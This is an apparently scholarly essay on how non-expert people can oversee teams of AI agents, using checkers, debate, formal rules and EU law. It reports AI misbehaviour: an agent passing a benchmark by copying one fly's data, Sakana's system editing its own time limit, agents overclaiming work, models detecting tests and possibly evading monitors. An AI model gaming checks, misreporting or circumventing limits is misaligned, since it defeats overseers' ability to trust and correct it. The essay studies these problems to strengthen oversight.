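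Even when an agent cites a correct page, it may have based its claim on something else. *TRACER* (2026) describes agents that cite a retrieved passage while relying on an earlier description of an image. Evidence drawn from an agent's work also covers only the places where the agent looked. One participant in the Microsoft studies complained of citations that "we can only validate by the path they go through". A family might get good evidence for the price of an annual pass and never learn that the aquarium sells a cheaper one on a page the agent didn't check.

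### Requirements in a formal language

A person or an AI model has to decide whether the agents met a requirement such as "use current prices". If people wrote requirements in a formal language, ordinary software could decide and would give the same answer every time. Temporal logic is a natural candidate because it expresses rules about what must happen over time. In one common notation, G means that something must hold throughout a period, so G[470,491](z < 1.69) requires z to stay below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491. A rule that agents must never pay before the manager approves could take a similar form.

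Researchers often describe such rules as easy for people to interpret. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, examined 25 papers that made this kind of claim and found that none had tested the claim with people. So they ran their own test with 62 adults, most recruited from the general public and some from research groups that specialise in formal methods. Only 13 rated themselves as familiar with formal methods.

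Each participant saw positions in a game of capture the flag, along with a set of rules for the blue team's robots. They had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win the game. If not, they had to say whether the rules were impossible to follow or allowed blue to lose. Each participant judged 30 cases, and the format of the rules varied from case to case between formulas, indented English text and decision trees.

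Participants got 45% right, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three answers. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong. The most worrying result for oversight is that participants tended to approve the rules. They were right more than half the time when the rules were sound, but less than half the time when the rules allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped looking once they found one winning plan.

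Participants preferred the English version, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Unfamiliar symbols therefore can't be the whole problem. Thinking through everything that a set of rules permits is hard in any notation.

An overseer who checks a finished run has an easier job, since there is only one sequence of events to compare with the rules. Siu and colleagues reanalysed data from an earlier study in which students and researchers with relevant training made this sort of comparison. These participants did better, but still had more trouble recognising violations than matches. Software could do the whole comparison, but the overseer would still have to confirm that the rules captured what they wanted, which is close to the task that people did so badly in the game.

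Siu and colleagues suggest showing people example runs alongside the rules, or several sets of rules to choose from. A purchasing manager might not notice that a rule requiring approval for "purchases" leaves out free trials that turn into paid contracts, but she would probably object to an example in which an agent signed up for one. Software could then check the agents' actions against formal rules in the background while she judges the examples. Formal rules suit spending limits and the order of approvals, but it is much less clear how anyone would write "use sources a sensible buyer would trust" in temporal logic.

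### The fly that stood in for the group

The main objection to this approach is that agents can meet every requirement using a method nobody would accept. Passi and Singh describe a case from the computational biology laboratory where they did fieldwork. Researchers there had recorded fruit flies while a small light went on and off, and asked an agent to compare the flies' speed in the two conditions. The agent copied one fly's data to represent all the others, when it should have calculated averages for each fly and then averaged those across the group.

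That fly happened to move at about the group's average speed, so the results fell within the benchmark's tolerance and the agent passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached the result.

It is easy to see how this happens. Suppose four flies walk at 6, 9, 11 and 14 millimetres per second. The average is 10, and an agent that used only the third fly would report 11. If the tolerance is 1.5, the answer passes. Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, use a test of this type for fly-behaviour tasks that have no known true answer. The agent passes if

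max |agent's value − scientist's value| ≤ ε

where ε is the tolerance and the maximum is taken over all the outputs. They set ε together with scientists, to allow for differences between valid solutions. But the test compares only values, so it can't distinguish a slightly different valid method from a lucky invalid one.

A checklist would have the same weakness. "Average speed with the light on" and "average speed with the light off" would both be ticked, with links to a tidy file of results. The assumption that one fly represents the group would be listed only if whoever compiled the list recognised it as a choice. The laboratory should add "calculate each fly separately" to the requirements for future runs, but that won't help with shortcuts nobody has thought of yet.

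The best reply comes from another task in the same laboratory, in which an agent had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "stance" (leg on the ground) or "swing" (leg in the air). The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, checked the work with a simple plot of the positions of the left and right front legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't, something went wrong before the labelling began.

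A second plot showed the speed of a leg, smoothed to remove noise, with a dotted line at 20. The leg counted as standing below the line and swinging above it. Shading marked the periods when the fly was walking, because the labels don't apply while it is grooming. Ryo accepted that an agent could validly use a more complicated classifier, but he liked the threshold because he could see the rule and the movement in the same picture.

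Ryo's plots test the method without requiring anyone to follow the agent's steps. Reading them takes knowledge of how flies walk, which an expert overseer can have without any training in AI. A plot with one point per fly would have exposed the single-fly shortcut just as easily, because the duplicated data would have put all the points in the same place. For the aquarium, a table with each person's ticket price and its source would reveal the estimated price, because it would have no source.

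Agents can draw these plots, but a person should look at them. Horstmann and colleagues found that Claude Code and Codex often inspected images of their own intermediate results and then misread them or explained the problem away. In one submitted solution, the markers meant to track the flies all sat beside them, which a person would hardly have missed. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and newer models may be better at this.

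Even a well-chosen plot may not reveal an error. Ryo described one that arises when an agent moves data between the programming languages Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one. If the agent overlooks the difference, every label shifts by one video frame. The legs still alternate, the speed still rises and falls, and the shading looks about right, so a biologist is unlikely to spot the error by eye. A software test could catch it, for instance by running the analysis on a short artificial recording whose correct labels are already known.

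## The case for having other AI systems check the work

Displays of steps or requirements help only if somebody has time to read them. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) had three experts on AI agents mark the step where each of 184 failed runs went wrong. This took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes a run, even though the experts knew that every run had failed. At that speed, a purchasing manager whose agents complete 30 jobs a week would need almost 14 hours a week to read the records, and she wouldn't understand much of what she read.

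An AI checker can read all of the agents' work. It can compare every price in a vendor memo with the page the price came from, and do the same for every other job that week. People who favour this approach conclude that the manager should stop trying to follow the work and judge only short extracts where something is doubtful. An extract might contain one line of the memo, the passage in the log that contradicts it, and a question about whether the support fee belongs in the total. She can answer that better than any model because it depends on what her company needs.

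Without an AI checker, usually nobody reads the log. Even an imperfect checker that reads everything could be a large improvement on a human overseer who skims one run in ten.

### Scoring results against stated goals

The simplest kind of AI checker, such as XAgen's judge, is a model with a marking scheme. How well it works depends a lot on who writes the scheme and when.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) has a model write the scheme from the user's request alone. Before evaluating the run, the model lists the expected outcome and any explicit conditions on sources, format, dates or numbers. The order matters because a model that has already read the agents' work may adopt their interpretation of the task. If the agents decided that support costs were optional, a scheme written afterwards might leave them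 out too.

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes AgentRx, a tool that applies the same idea to individual steps. A model first writes rules that a correct run should satisfy. AgentRx then tests each step against each rule and gives the judge a list of the results, which is much easier to follow than the raw log. For the vendor comparison, one rule might require an agent to open a vendor's own pricing page before recording a price. The list would show that the third subagent recorded a price at step 14 without doing so, and the judge would decide whether that matters. Like OrchVis, AgentRx can check only the rules it has.

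### Finding the agent and the step at fault

A bad score tells the manager that something went wrong, but she also needs to know which agent to correct. Researchers call this problem failure attribution, and many of them look for the "decisive error". Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. For any step t, imagine that the agent had acted correctly at that point and that the rest of the run had followed from the correction. Step t is a decisive error if

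Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0

When several steps pass this test, the earliest one counts. Suppose the orchestrator asks a subagent for "the price" without saying that the company has 50 users, the subagent copies the price for ten users, and the final comparison uses that figure. Correcting either the instruction or the copied price would fix the comparison. The orchestrator is at fault under this definition because its mistake came first.

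Zhang and colleagues used this definition in Who&When, the first benchmark for the problem, which contains the 184 failed runs their experts had marked. They tried three ways of having a model search a log. In the first, the model read the whole log at once and named the agent and the step. In the second, it read the steps in order and stopped at the first one it judged to be a mistake. In the third, it picked the half of the log it judged to contain the mistake, then kept halving that part until one step remained, which takes seven choices for a log of 128 steps.

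As the checker, GPT-4o found the right agent in 53.5% of runs when it read the whole log at once, and the right step in 14.2% when it went step by step. No method achieved both figures. Reading the log all at once was worse than random guessing at finding the step, probably because models struggle to pick out one detail in a long text. On the longest logs, with roughly 90 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step.

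Tracing how an error spreads gave better results. Liao and colleagues' method, EMFA, starts at the wrong final answer and works backwards to find the earlier steps that supplied its information. A model then goes forward along that path and marks where an error entered, where later steps passed it on and where an agent corrected it. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This produces up to four possible causes of the failure, and for each one the model considers, without rerunning the agents, whether a correction would have prevented it.

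In the vendor example, EMFA would trace the wrong total back to the price for ten users, and then trace that price back to the vague instruction. The comparison at the end also contains a wrong number, but only because of the earlier mistake.

Liao and colleagues report the best step-level results among the eleven methods they compared on the full benchmark. Newer models also do much better than older ones, even without an elaborate method. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply prompted current models to find the fault. On the benchmark's longer logs, Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of runs and the right step in 36%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of only about 28 such logs. At that size, a single log would change a score by 3.6 points, so a close comparison with EMFA would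 be misleading.

The logs in Who&When record what the agents wrote but not the instructions and other text they received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs with complete logs. A checker that could search the log for what it needed found the step that caused the failure in 30% of runs. Without the inputs and the description of the system, that fell to 17%. A company that uses an AI checker should therefore give it the complete log.

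| Checker | Test set | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First methods, with GPT-4o (2025) | Who&When, 184 logs | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| EMFA, with GPT-4o (2026) | Who&When, 58 logs from Magentic-One | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| EMFA, with GPT-4o (2026) | Who&When, 126 shorter logs | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, simply prompted (2026) | Who&When, about 28 longer logs | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Checker that searches complete logs (2026) | TraceElephant, 220 logs | 59.1% | 26.1% |

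The last row gives the results when the checker didn't have the correct answer to the task, since an overseer rarely has it. With the correct answer, the checker found the right agent in 65.9% of runs. Letting it rerun the agents from a suspected step helped only slightly.

A checker that finds the right agent two times out of three is of some use to an untrained overseer. The manager can have the agents redo the research on the third vendor without knowing which click went wrong. An approximate location can also help. When Zhang and colleagues accepted any answer within five steps of the actual error, the method that reads the whole log at once succeeded in 43% of the Magentic-One logs. All three of their methods also correctly identified WebSurfer as the agent that most often caused these failures, which would help someone deciding which agent to watch.

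However, both benchmarks contain only failed runs, so they don't measure how often a checker would blame an agent when nothing was wrong. This matters a great deal for silent errors, where the overseer doesn't know whether anything went wrong. The right answer also depends on the rule for assigning blame. Suppose an agent invents a price and a reviewing agent misses it. Under the definition in Who&When, the blame would normally fall on the invention, but Chen and colleagues blame the reviewer, because catching the error was its job. Even with a shared rule, their annotators' first answers had an agreement score of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

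AI models may be able to get better at checking work. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the internal activations of seven small open models. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, a probe identified the faulty step in 48% of the shorter logs, while the model itself, given the best prompt, found it in 14%. So the model's activations contained information about the fault that didn't reach its answers. Developers could use this information to build better checkers, but customers of commercial models usually can't inspect the activations.

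### Summaries built on summaries

Sometimes the manager wants to know what happened overnight, even if nothing failed. The log may be too long to summarise well in one step, so a system can build the summary in layers. Software cuts the log into sections, ideally between subtasks. A model summarises each section, then summarises groups of those summaries, and continues until the result is short enough to read. If each layer is a tenth as long as the one below, a log of 100,000 words becomes 10,000, then 1,000, then 100. Each sentence should link to the text it came from, so that a reader can trace a doubtful claim back to the log.

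Sheng and colleagues gave developers a layered view that follows this pattern, with a table of plans at the top and the log at the bottom. An AI checker can use layers too. *DCFA* (2026) describes ECHO, which represents the log as a hierarchy and combines judgements from several perspectives. In the comparison by Liao and colleagues, ECHO found the right step in 26.8% of the Magentic-One logs, while a model that read each log all at once found it in 5.2%. Some of that gain may have come from the extra perspectives rather than the layers.

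Each layer of summary can also lose details. If each layer has a 90% chance of keeping a particular detail, the chance that it survives three layers is 0.9³, or about 73%. In practice, the losses are unlikely to be random, because summaries tend to keep what is typical. A summary of the vendor research would probably keep all four prices but might drop the remark that one came from an archived page. The manager can't follow a link from a sentence that was left out. It would be safer to have a checker search the full log for such exceptions first, then quote them in the top summary.

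The summary should also start from the agents' recorded actions. An orchestrator's report often summarises its subagents' reports and can repeat their mistakes. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5, which acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. If a checker just summarises those claims again, it will pass any mistakes in them on to the manager.

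### Two models argue and a person decides

In debate, an approach that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, the person reads two opposing cases. Suppose the memo recommends vendor B as the cheapest. One model has to argue that this is right, and another that it is wrong. They write short arguments in rounds, and after the first round each can respond to what the other wrote. The manager reads the exchange and decides.

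The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to expose, since the opposing model will look for the weakest point in a false case. If vendor B's price excludes support, the second model has a strong incentive to point that out. The manager then has to judge only the disputed fee, not the rest of the log.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a large early test with human judges and AI debaters. Each question was about a science-fiction story and came with the right answer and a tempting wrong one. Only the debaters could read the story. Each debater wrote three arguments of up to 150 words and could quote from the story. Software compared each quotation with the text and marked it as verified or unverified.

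The 21 judges, whom the researchers had selected and trained, chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time with no help. In a third condition, called consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, and that answer was wrong half the time. Judges got 78% right in this condition. They were equally accurate overall whether or not they could question the debaters. In debates without questions, the answers they gave with at least 75% confidence were right 94% of the time.

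These judges lacked access to a text, which is different from lacking technical training. With the story in front of them, they could have answered most of the questions themselves. An overseer with a log too long to read is in a similar position, and software could verify quotations from a log just as easily. But some quotations would be program code, and confirming that a line is in the log doesn't help someone who can't read code.

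In a newer study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used judges who lacked expertise in the subject. They recruited 507 people online for five experiments on scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as "mirror life", hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended rival statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

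Judges chose the right statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and its final score is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, without having subject experts verify them. A company would be unwise to approve a large contract based on one such verdict.

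Groups of judges did better. When the researchers combined the separate answers of several judges who had read the debate, giving more weight to confident answers, the groups were right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% before the debate. Having the judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further. For an important decision, the manager could ask two colleagues to read the same exchange and vote without discussing it first.

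Debate can also reward style. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 369 people, who judged debates about four detective stories they had not read. In 64 of the 68 debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as padding, jargon or a logical fallacy. On average, the tricks shifted verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. That probably overstates the effect in ordinary debates, because the researchers kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one of six AI judges. Only 30% of the people who saw a trick could say afterwards which side had used it.

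Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Each story had a fixed speaking order, so part of this gap may exist only because two of the stories were harder. Judges who explained their verdict by pointing to physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other explanations. A debate display for agents' work might therefore put quotations from the log at the top and the arguments underneath. But nobody in these studies judged a debate about an agent's run, so it's hard to say how much of this would apply to agents' work.

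### Who checks the checker?

A manager who can't read the log can't easily tell whether the checker has read it correctly. If the checker reports no problems, she sees the same message whether the work is sound or the checker missed a fault. She would also struggle to recognize a false alarm written in confident technical language.

The experiments with a single adviser suggest how this could go wrong. When Khan and colleagues used AI models as judges, accuracy fell as the adviser became more persuasive. *Confirmation bias* (2025) links this set-up to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) studied people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. When a single adviser disagreed with their initial beliefs, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7% overall, and it fell further among people with mainstream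 views, from 65.5% to 52.6%. Both groups judged more accurately after a debate. These advisers had instructions to defend false answers about half the time. A real checker should be wrong much less often, but when it is, a manager who had the right answer may give it up.

Putting another model in the manager's place doesn't reliably solve the problem. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. They also cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) as finding that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

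A checker may also make the same mistakes as the agents. If one model misreads a pricing table, another copy of that model may well misread it in the same way. Suppose three checkers are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right in 89.6% of cases (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). If they all make the same errors, the majority is right in 80% of cases, the same as a single checker.

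Carro and colleagues deliberately created shared errors by instructing some AI judges to hold a false belief. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outnumbered judges who were right gave up the correct answer during discussion in 16.5% of cases, while outnumbered judges who were wrong adopted it in only 8.6%. In panels that mixed models from different companies, outnumbered judges gave up the correct answer in 11.1% of cases and adopted it in 27.8%, so discussion tended to favor the correct answer.

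Good test results may not prove that a checker is reliable either, because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave differently when they do. Smyth and colleagues call this a major threat to current safety benchmarks. They tried to reduce it in their own tests by giving agents ordinary-sounding requests, but nobody can be sure that a checker that is careful in a test will be as careful in routine work. Agents might also learn to evade monitoring, and then a report of no problems would be weak evidence that there were none.

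### Independence, logs and error rates

Supporters of AI checkers have reasonable answers to these objections. A company can choose a checker from a different developer than the agents' model, or use several and collect their verdicts separately. In the mixed panels of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, although the judges also had different personas, which may have contributed. But forcing agreement lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% in panels of three copies of the same model. So if two checkers disagree about a vendor's price, the software should show the manager the disagreement rather than make the checkers settle it, because the disagreement is a good sign that the price needs her attention.

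Checking an agent's report against the log reduces how much people have to rely on a model's judgement. Smyth and colleagues asked agents to review sets of files and then tested whether their reports were true. Ordinary software first found every line that occurs in only one file. If one of those lines appeared in the agent's tool output, the agent had seen at least part of that file. The software could then list which files the agent had seen any of and which it hadn't. An AI judge compared the agent's report with this list and decided whether the agent had claimed a complete review, admitted that it had missed files or failed to mention them.

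The judge only had to interpret the report, not work out from the log what the agent had done. A manager could often interpret the report herself. If, according to the report, the agents compared four price lists, but the software recorded them opening only three, she can see the problem without a model's help. The method has limits, since a single line is enough for a file to count as touched, so an agent could touch every file and still read them badly.

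If the checker's error rates were measured, the manager would know how much to trust its verdicts. If 20 of 100 runs contain a serious error, a checker that catches 80% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones will flag 16 bad runs and eight sound ones. She then looks at 24 runs instead of 100, and two-thirds of the flags are justified. Four of the 76 runs she never looks at contain a serious error. She might accept that from agents that order stationery but not from agents that pay suppliers.

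Those rates are invented, and real ones should come from the agents' ordinary work. To measure them, somebody has to read a random sample of runs in full, including some that the checker passed, and repeat this whenever the company changes the agents' model or the checker's. The 84 hours that experts spent on 184 logs give some idea of how long this takes. An untrained overseer can't do this, so her employer or the company that sells the product has to.

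## The case against relying on the untrained user

An employer that measures the error rates of its AI checkers has taken over part of the overseer's job. Passi and Singh, writing for the research institute Data & Society, want to take much more of that job away from the overseer. They object to the "human-in-the-loop" approach, in which a company places a person somewhere in an automated process and then treats the process as supervised. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it assured users that "you're always in control", because the agent asks permission before consequential actions and users can stop it at any point. The purchasing manager has both powers over her vendor comparison, but they don't help her if she doesn't know that one vendor's price covers ten users when her company has 50.

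The laboratory staff Passi and Singh observed were biologists and computer scientists who could read code and logs. They tested coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, looking for faults in test tasks, usually after the run had ended, so we can't infer from their experience how often ordinary office work goes wrong.

### From goal to plan to execution

An agent turns the user's goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and it can go wrong at either step. Passi and Singh use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the space between the user's request and the agent's actions. Suppose the manager asks for the cheapest vendor. The orchestrator plans to compare list prices, which leaves out support. When a subagent can't load a pricing page, it uses an archived copy. The manager knows her goal and sees the memo, but the agents made both decisions in between. Replacing the archived price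 would still leave support out of the comparison. In a team of agents, the gap recurs at each handover, because a step in the orchestrator's plan becomes a goal for a subagent, which must make its own plan.

In 2024, the company Sakana AI introduced a system meant to automate scientific research. Users could limit how long an experiment ran. When experiments exceeded the limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, though it should have made the experiments faster. Someone who saw only the results would have had no reason to suspect this.

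Better agents will make such failures rarer, but Passi and Singh argue that reliable agents can be harder to oversee because people stop expecting mistakes. If one job in five contains a serious error, a manager with 30 jobs a week gets six errors and stays alert. If the rate is one in 300, she gets one error every ten weeks and has probably got out of the habit of looking. She is still far better off with the more reliable team, but it would be a mistake to rely on her to catch the remaining errors.

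### Four conditions, two of them neglected

Passi and Singh list four things that a person needs in order to oversee agents.

| Condition | What the overseer needs | In the vendor comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A realistic idea of what the agents can do, how they fail and what the controls are for | Knowing that agents sometimes estimate a price they couldn't find |
| Observation | A view of the steps, assumptions and sources that she can interpret | Seeing that one price came from an archived page |
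| Control | The means to limit the agents' tools, data and actions | Letting the agents read websites but not accept a vendor's terms |
| Intervention | The chance to pause, redirect, undo or stop the work in time | Stopping the memo before it reaches the finance director |

Intervention depends on control, knowledge and observation. Yet in the agent systems that Passi and Singh looked at, builders put most of their effort into intervention, some into control, and little into knowledge and observation. This is partly because a confirmation prompt is much easier to add than a usable account of what an agent has done, and builders can offer a choice of autonomy levels without explaining which failures each level makes more likely. Passi and Singh also blame the market, which often rewards products that finish the work smoothly over products that let people inspect it. That is plausible, although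 Anthropic promises that Cowork will provide citations and lay out its steps, which suggests that inspection has some commercial appeal too.

Even control requires a good deal of knowledge. The laboratory team debated how much of the scientific method to put in an agent's instructions. A minimal prompt gave the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made helper functions. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal one used more tokens and cost more. An expert in the method also has to write the maximal prompt, which uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save. The purchasing manager can easily specify 50 users, current prices and the cost of support, but she can't tell the agent to avoid mistakes she has never heard of.

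### Moral crumple zones

Passi and Singh use the term "moral crumple zone", from a 2019 article by Madeleine Clare Elish, for a person who takes the blame for a failure they were in no position to prevent. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the blamed person shields the system and the companies behind it from most of the blame.

Suppose the company signs with vendor B and then discovers that support doubles the bill. The manager approved the memo, but an agent had left out the support fees, the product's designers had decided what the memo would show, and her employer expected her to review 30 memos a week on top of her other work. Anyone who asks only who approved the memo will blame her. That is unfair, and it leaves the cause in place, so the next memo may omit the fees too.

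Overseers sometimes deserve the blame. If the display clearly marked the support fees as missing, and the manager had the time to read it and the authority to send the memo back, she made a mistake of her own. An employer can reasonably use the four conditions to judge whether an overseer is at fault.

### Whether overseeing agents wears away skill

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that even an overseer who starts with the right skills will gradually lose them. (Passi co-wrote both works, so they aren't independent support for this view.) People who delegate a task practise it less, so they lose some of their skill, including the sense that something looks wrong, and catch fewer errors. As the agents improve, the cases that still need a person are the rare and difficult ones. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation.

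If the argument is right, untrained overseers could lose their main advantage, their knowledge of the subject. The manager notices an implausible price because she compared vendors by hand for years. Her successor, who has only read agents' memos, may never learn to do so. Mitchell and colleagues worry particularly about people who use AI while still learning a task.

Most of the evidence, however, doesn't come from studies of agents. To show that people have difficulty taking over from an automated system, Mitchell and colleagues cite research on older automation, including Endsley and Kiris (1995) and a study by Cummings and colleagues (2013) of boredom in people supervising several unmanned vehicles. For the loss of skill itself, they cite Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied endoscopists after exposure to AI in colonoscopy. That study is more relevant, but it was observational, so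 other changes in the clinics could account for some of the effect. They also cite Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), who reported reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, but this is weak evidence about people's ability to find mistakes in an agent's work.

The best evidence on agents comes from *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), a study of experienced developers who oversaw coding agents. According to Mitchell and colleagues, these developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also became distant from the code they had to review, which made even simple problems hard to find and fix. So people who can read code take risky shortcuts when they oversee agents. But the findings don't show that the developers' skills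 declined, since they may have taken similar shortcuts from the start. To show a decline, researchers would have to test the same overseers before and after months of working with agents.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. AI companies commonly train models on people's approval. If a tired overseer quickly approves a confident, easily skimmed summary and the company counts that approval as a success, training will favour similar summaries. The agents would then get better at winning approval without getting better at the work. A company could guard against this by having someone carefully recheck a sample of approved runs before using the approvals in training.

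One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that the user of a search engine judges the page it returns, whereas the user of an agent has to authorise its actions while keeping track of a plan with many steps. This makes agents harder to oversee, but people can get better at hard tasks with practice. Loss of skill is a serious possibility that employers have good reason to watch for, but any figure for how fast it happens with agents would be unreliable.

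### What builders and employers would do instead

Neither paper proposes removing the user. Passi and Singh want the people who build agents and the organisations that deploy them to create conditions in which a user's oversight can help.

Much of that preparation happens before the run. Builders can let users restrict the agents' access to folders and outside services, cap computing time and the number of tool calls, and require approval for consequential actions. For the vendor comparison, a user might let the agents read websites and write to one spreadsheet, but give them no access to email or payment. Such limits work even when nobody is watching, provided the agents can't change them. The Sakana system tried to edit its own time limit, so agents should have no access to the software that enforces their limits.

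Passi and Singh also ask builders to let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it, and to match the level of detail to the user. A novice may need alerts and short summaries, while an expert doing high-stakes work probably needs the full traces. The fourth view overlaps with the other three here, but disagrees with them over whether a good display is enough.

Passi and Singh advise deployers to make audit rights a condition of adopting a product, including access to the logs of any incident, independent assessment, and clear rules on how long the vendor keeps records. The organisation should define an "incident" in advance and include results that look right but came from an unacceptable method, as when one fruit fly stood in for the group. It should also name the people who can halt the agents, revoke their passwords, demand a rerun or contest a result, and count this work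 as part of their workload. For example, the purchasing manager might get three hours a week to review memos, a colleague who can read logs, and the right to reject a memo without proving it wrong.

To protect people's skills, Mitchell and colleagues suggest that overseers regularly do the task without AI, take enforced breaks and rotate between jobs. They also suggest that no one who benefits from the work's approval should review it. Their most useful suggestion is probably the "canary", a known error planted in the agents' work to see whether the overseer catches it. Airport security tests baggage X-ray screeners in a similar way. An employer could put a wrong price in one memo a month, then reduce the manager's workload or offer her training if she keeps missing the errors.

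Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the data in performance reviews. Managers could then use the canary to blame the overseer. The proposals also come largely from aviation, medicine and general research on attention, so their effect on people who oversee agents is uncertain. Users may not welcome them either, since early evidence suggests that people tend to dislike designs that reduce overreliance.

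### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act divides the duties in a similar way. It calls the company that builds a system and puts it on the market a provider, and the organisation that uses it a deployer. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text as amended in July 2026, lists what overseers must be able to do "as appropriate and proportionate":

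- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor its operation
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely

This is close to the four conditions of Passi and Singh, and it includes the two that builders neglect.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where they control them, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the amendments of July 2026 left the wording on competence unchanged. But the article doesn't specify a qualification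 or a number of hours, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so an employer could easily satisfy that wording with a short course.

Both articles apply only to high-risk systems. These are either regulated products or their safety components, or systems that serve purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, in areas that the law firm Arthur Cox summarises as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. An agent that screens CVs would normally count as high-risk, but one that compares four software vendors would not, however much money depends on the comparison.

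General-purpose office agents are harder to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) propose that a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. The guidelines aren't binding, but on this reading some products sold to offices could fall under Article 14. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement doesn't change a system's classification under the draft, so a provider can't avoid that classification by adding a human reviewer.

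None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The delay is partly due to late technical standards. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then.

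Article 4 already applies, and it covers all AI systems. It used to require organisations to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Since July 2026, they have only had to take measures to help staff develop that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. It is the only one of the three articles that currently helps the purchasing manager.

Some legal scholars doubt that Article 14 can work for agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticises it for assuming that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that someone can halt or reverse its actions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that the article requires a choice of oversight method for each individual case, which no existing software for controlling agents can deliver. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) suggest a solution by defining oversight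 to include arrangements made in advance and revised in a cycle of specifying, running and inspecting the work. Under their reading, organising that cycle could be the deployer's duty under Article 26. If reacting to an agent's actions isn't effective enough by itself, Article 14 would also oblige providers to design for advance oversight. This would bring the law close to what Passi and Singh recommend, but the EU's courts would ultimately decide whether the reading is correct.

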